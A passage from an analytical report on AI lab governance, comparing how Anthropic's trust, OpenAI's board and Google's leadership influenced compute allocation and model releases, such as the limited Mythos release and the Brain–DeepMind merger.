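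If the trustees influenced the limited release, they more likely did so through advice than through board votes, because their appointees did not yet have a majority. Anthropic announced the release on 7 April. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that a week later the company announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan to the board and that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority.

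The Wall Street Journal was more impressed by the trust's formal powers. Its article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust could block important decisions, on terms Anthropic had not disclosed. One such power has since become clearer. Managers normally make the final decision on risk assessments, but Sharma explains that both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks. There is no public sign that anyone used this power with Mythos.

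There is also no account of how the limited release affected Anthropic's compute. Serving 40 organisations surely takes less compute than serving the public, so the decision may have left computers free for a couple of months. Executives could have used them for safety research, for training the next model or for existing customers. A trustee who cared how they were used would have had to ask separately.

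The trustees might be better placed to ask now. Christopher Stubbs, whom Anthropic added to the trust in October 2026, was Harvard's dean of science for six years and the first project scientist of a large observatory. He has probably seen many research groups argue over shared money and equipment. But Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. That isn't improper, but trustees who could imagine working at the company may be less inclined to annoy its managers.

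Anthropic's managers also do much to define what the trustees check. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that the report "lays out how we define success against that charter". The report assesses progress under five headings and ends with a commentary by the trustees. Publishing a definition of success is better than leaving the mission vague, but the executives drafted the standard and the trustees commented on the results, a division of work that is also usual for budgets.

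The same autumn, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which would give to charities and might support people harmed by AI. The shares would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing. This sets aside resources for the mission, but the fund is separate from the trust and, like the OpenAI Foundation's grants, gives the company's own safety researchers no extra compute.

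### Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind

Google, by comparison, has no mission body. Shareholders elect the board of its parent company, Alphabet, and the two founders hold a majority of the votes. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. Pichai said Google's computing resources would back the combined group.

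The proposal to pool resources came at least partly from below the chief executive. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, recalled in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a one-page memo arguing that Google was foolish to split its people, compute and ideas among separate efforts. As at the manufacturer Bower studied, someone who knew the work made the proposal and the chief executive approved it. In 2024 Pichai moved more model-building teams into Google DeepMind, along with Google Research's responsible-AI teams. Neither move seems to have needed a vote by Alphabet's directors, and there is no public sign of one.

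The merger of DeepMind and Google Brain reallocated an enormous amount of compute, probably more than any of the disputes at OpenAI did. It drew less attention because no outside body had a competing claim. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, and that Google had turned them down. If they had succeeded, a separate board might have been able to refuse the merger, though DeepMind would still have depended on Google for compute.

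Executives at Google, which is not mission-controlled, divided research resources in much the same way as those at OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes it harder to attribute the pattern at those two labs to something unusual about their boards. It does not show that mission control has no effect, because nobody can observe what Google would have done under a trust.

### How the episodes fit the predictions

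| Episode | Who apparently decided | Known part of the board or trust | Comparison with the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% promise | Executives | A director helped make the promise; no known enforcement | Fits: a public promise did not work as an earmark |
| Altman's dismissal | The board, until staff and investors forced a reversal | Dismissed the chief executive | Fits: the board acted on an appointment and lacked information |
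| OpenAI's 2026 pauses | Executives and senior staff | None stated | Partly fits: executives allocated, but gave up growth to do it |
| Limited release of Mythos | Anthropic's leaders | Trustees reportedly encouraged it | Fits weakly: any influence was over a release, not a budget |
| Google's merger | The chief executive | None known | Fits: the same division of work without mission control |

The cases' agreement with the theory is weaker evidence than it looks, because of how they became public. The press reports dismissals and resignations over missing compute, but rarely hears about directors who question next quarter's allocation and get a good answer. The companies' own announcements are biased the other way, since a lab about to sell shares has a strong incentive to present a pause as its leaders' considered choice rather than a committee's demand.

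The prediction that directors usually see only one plan remains untested. No one involved in these episodes has said what options a board saw when it approved a compute budget, or whether it saw a compute budget at all.
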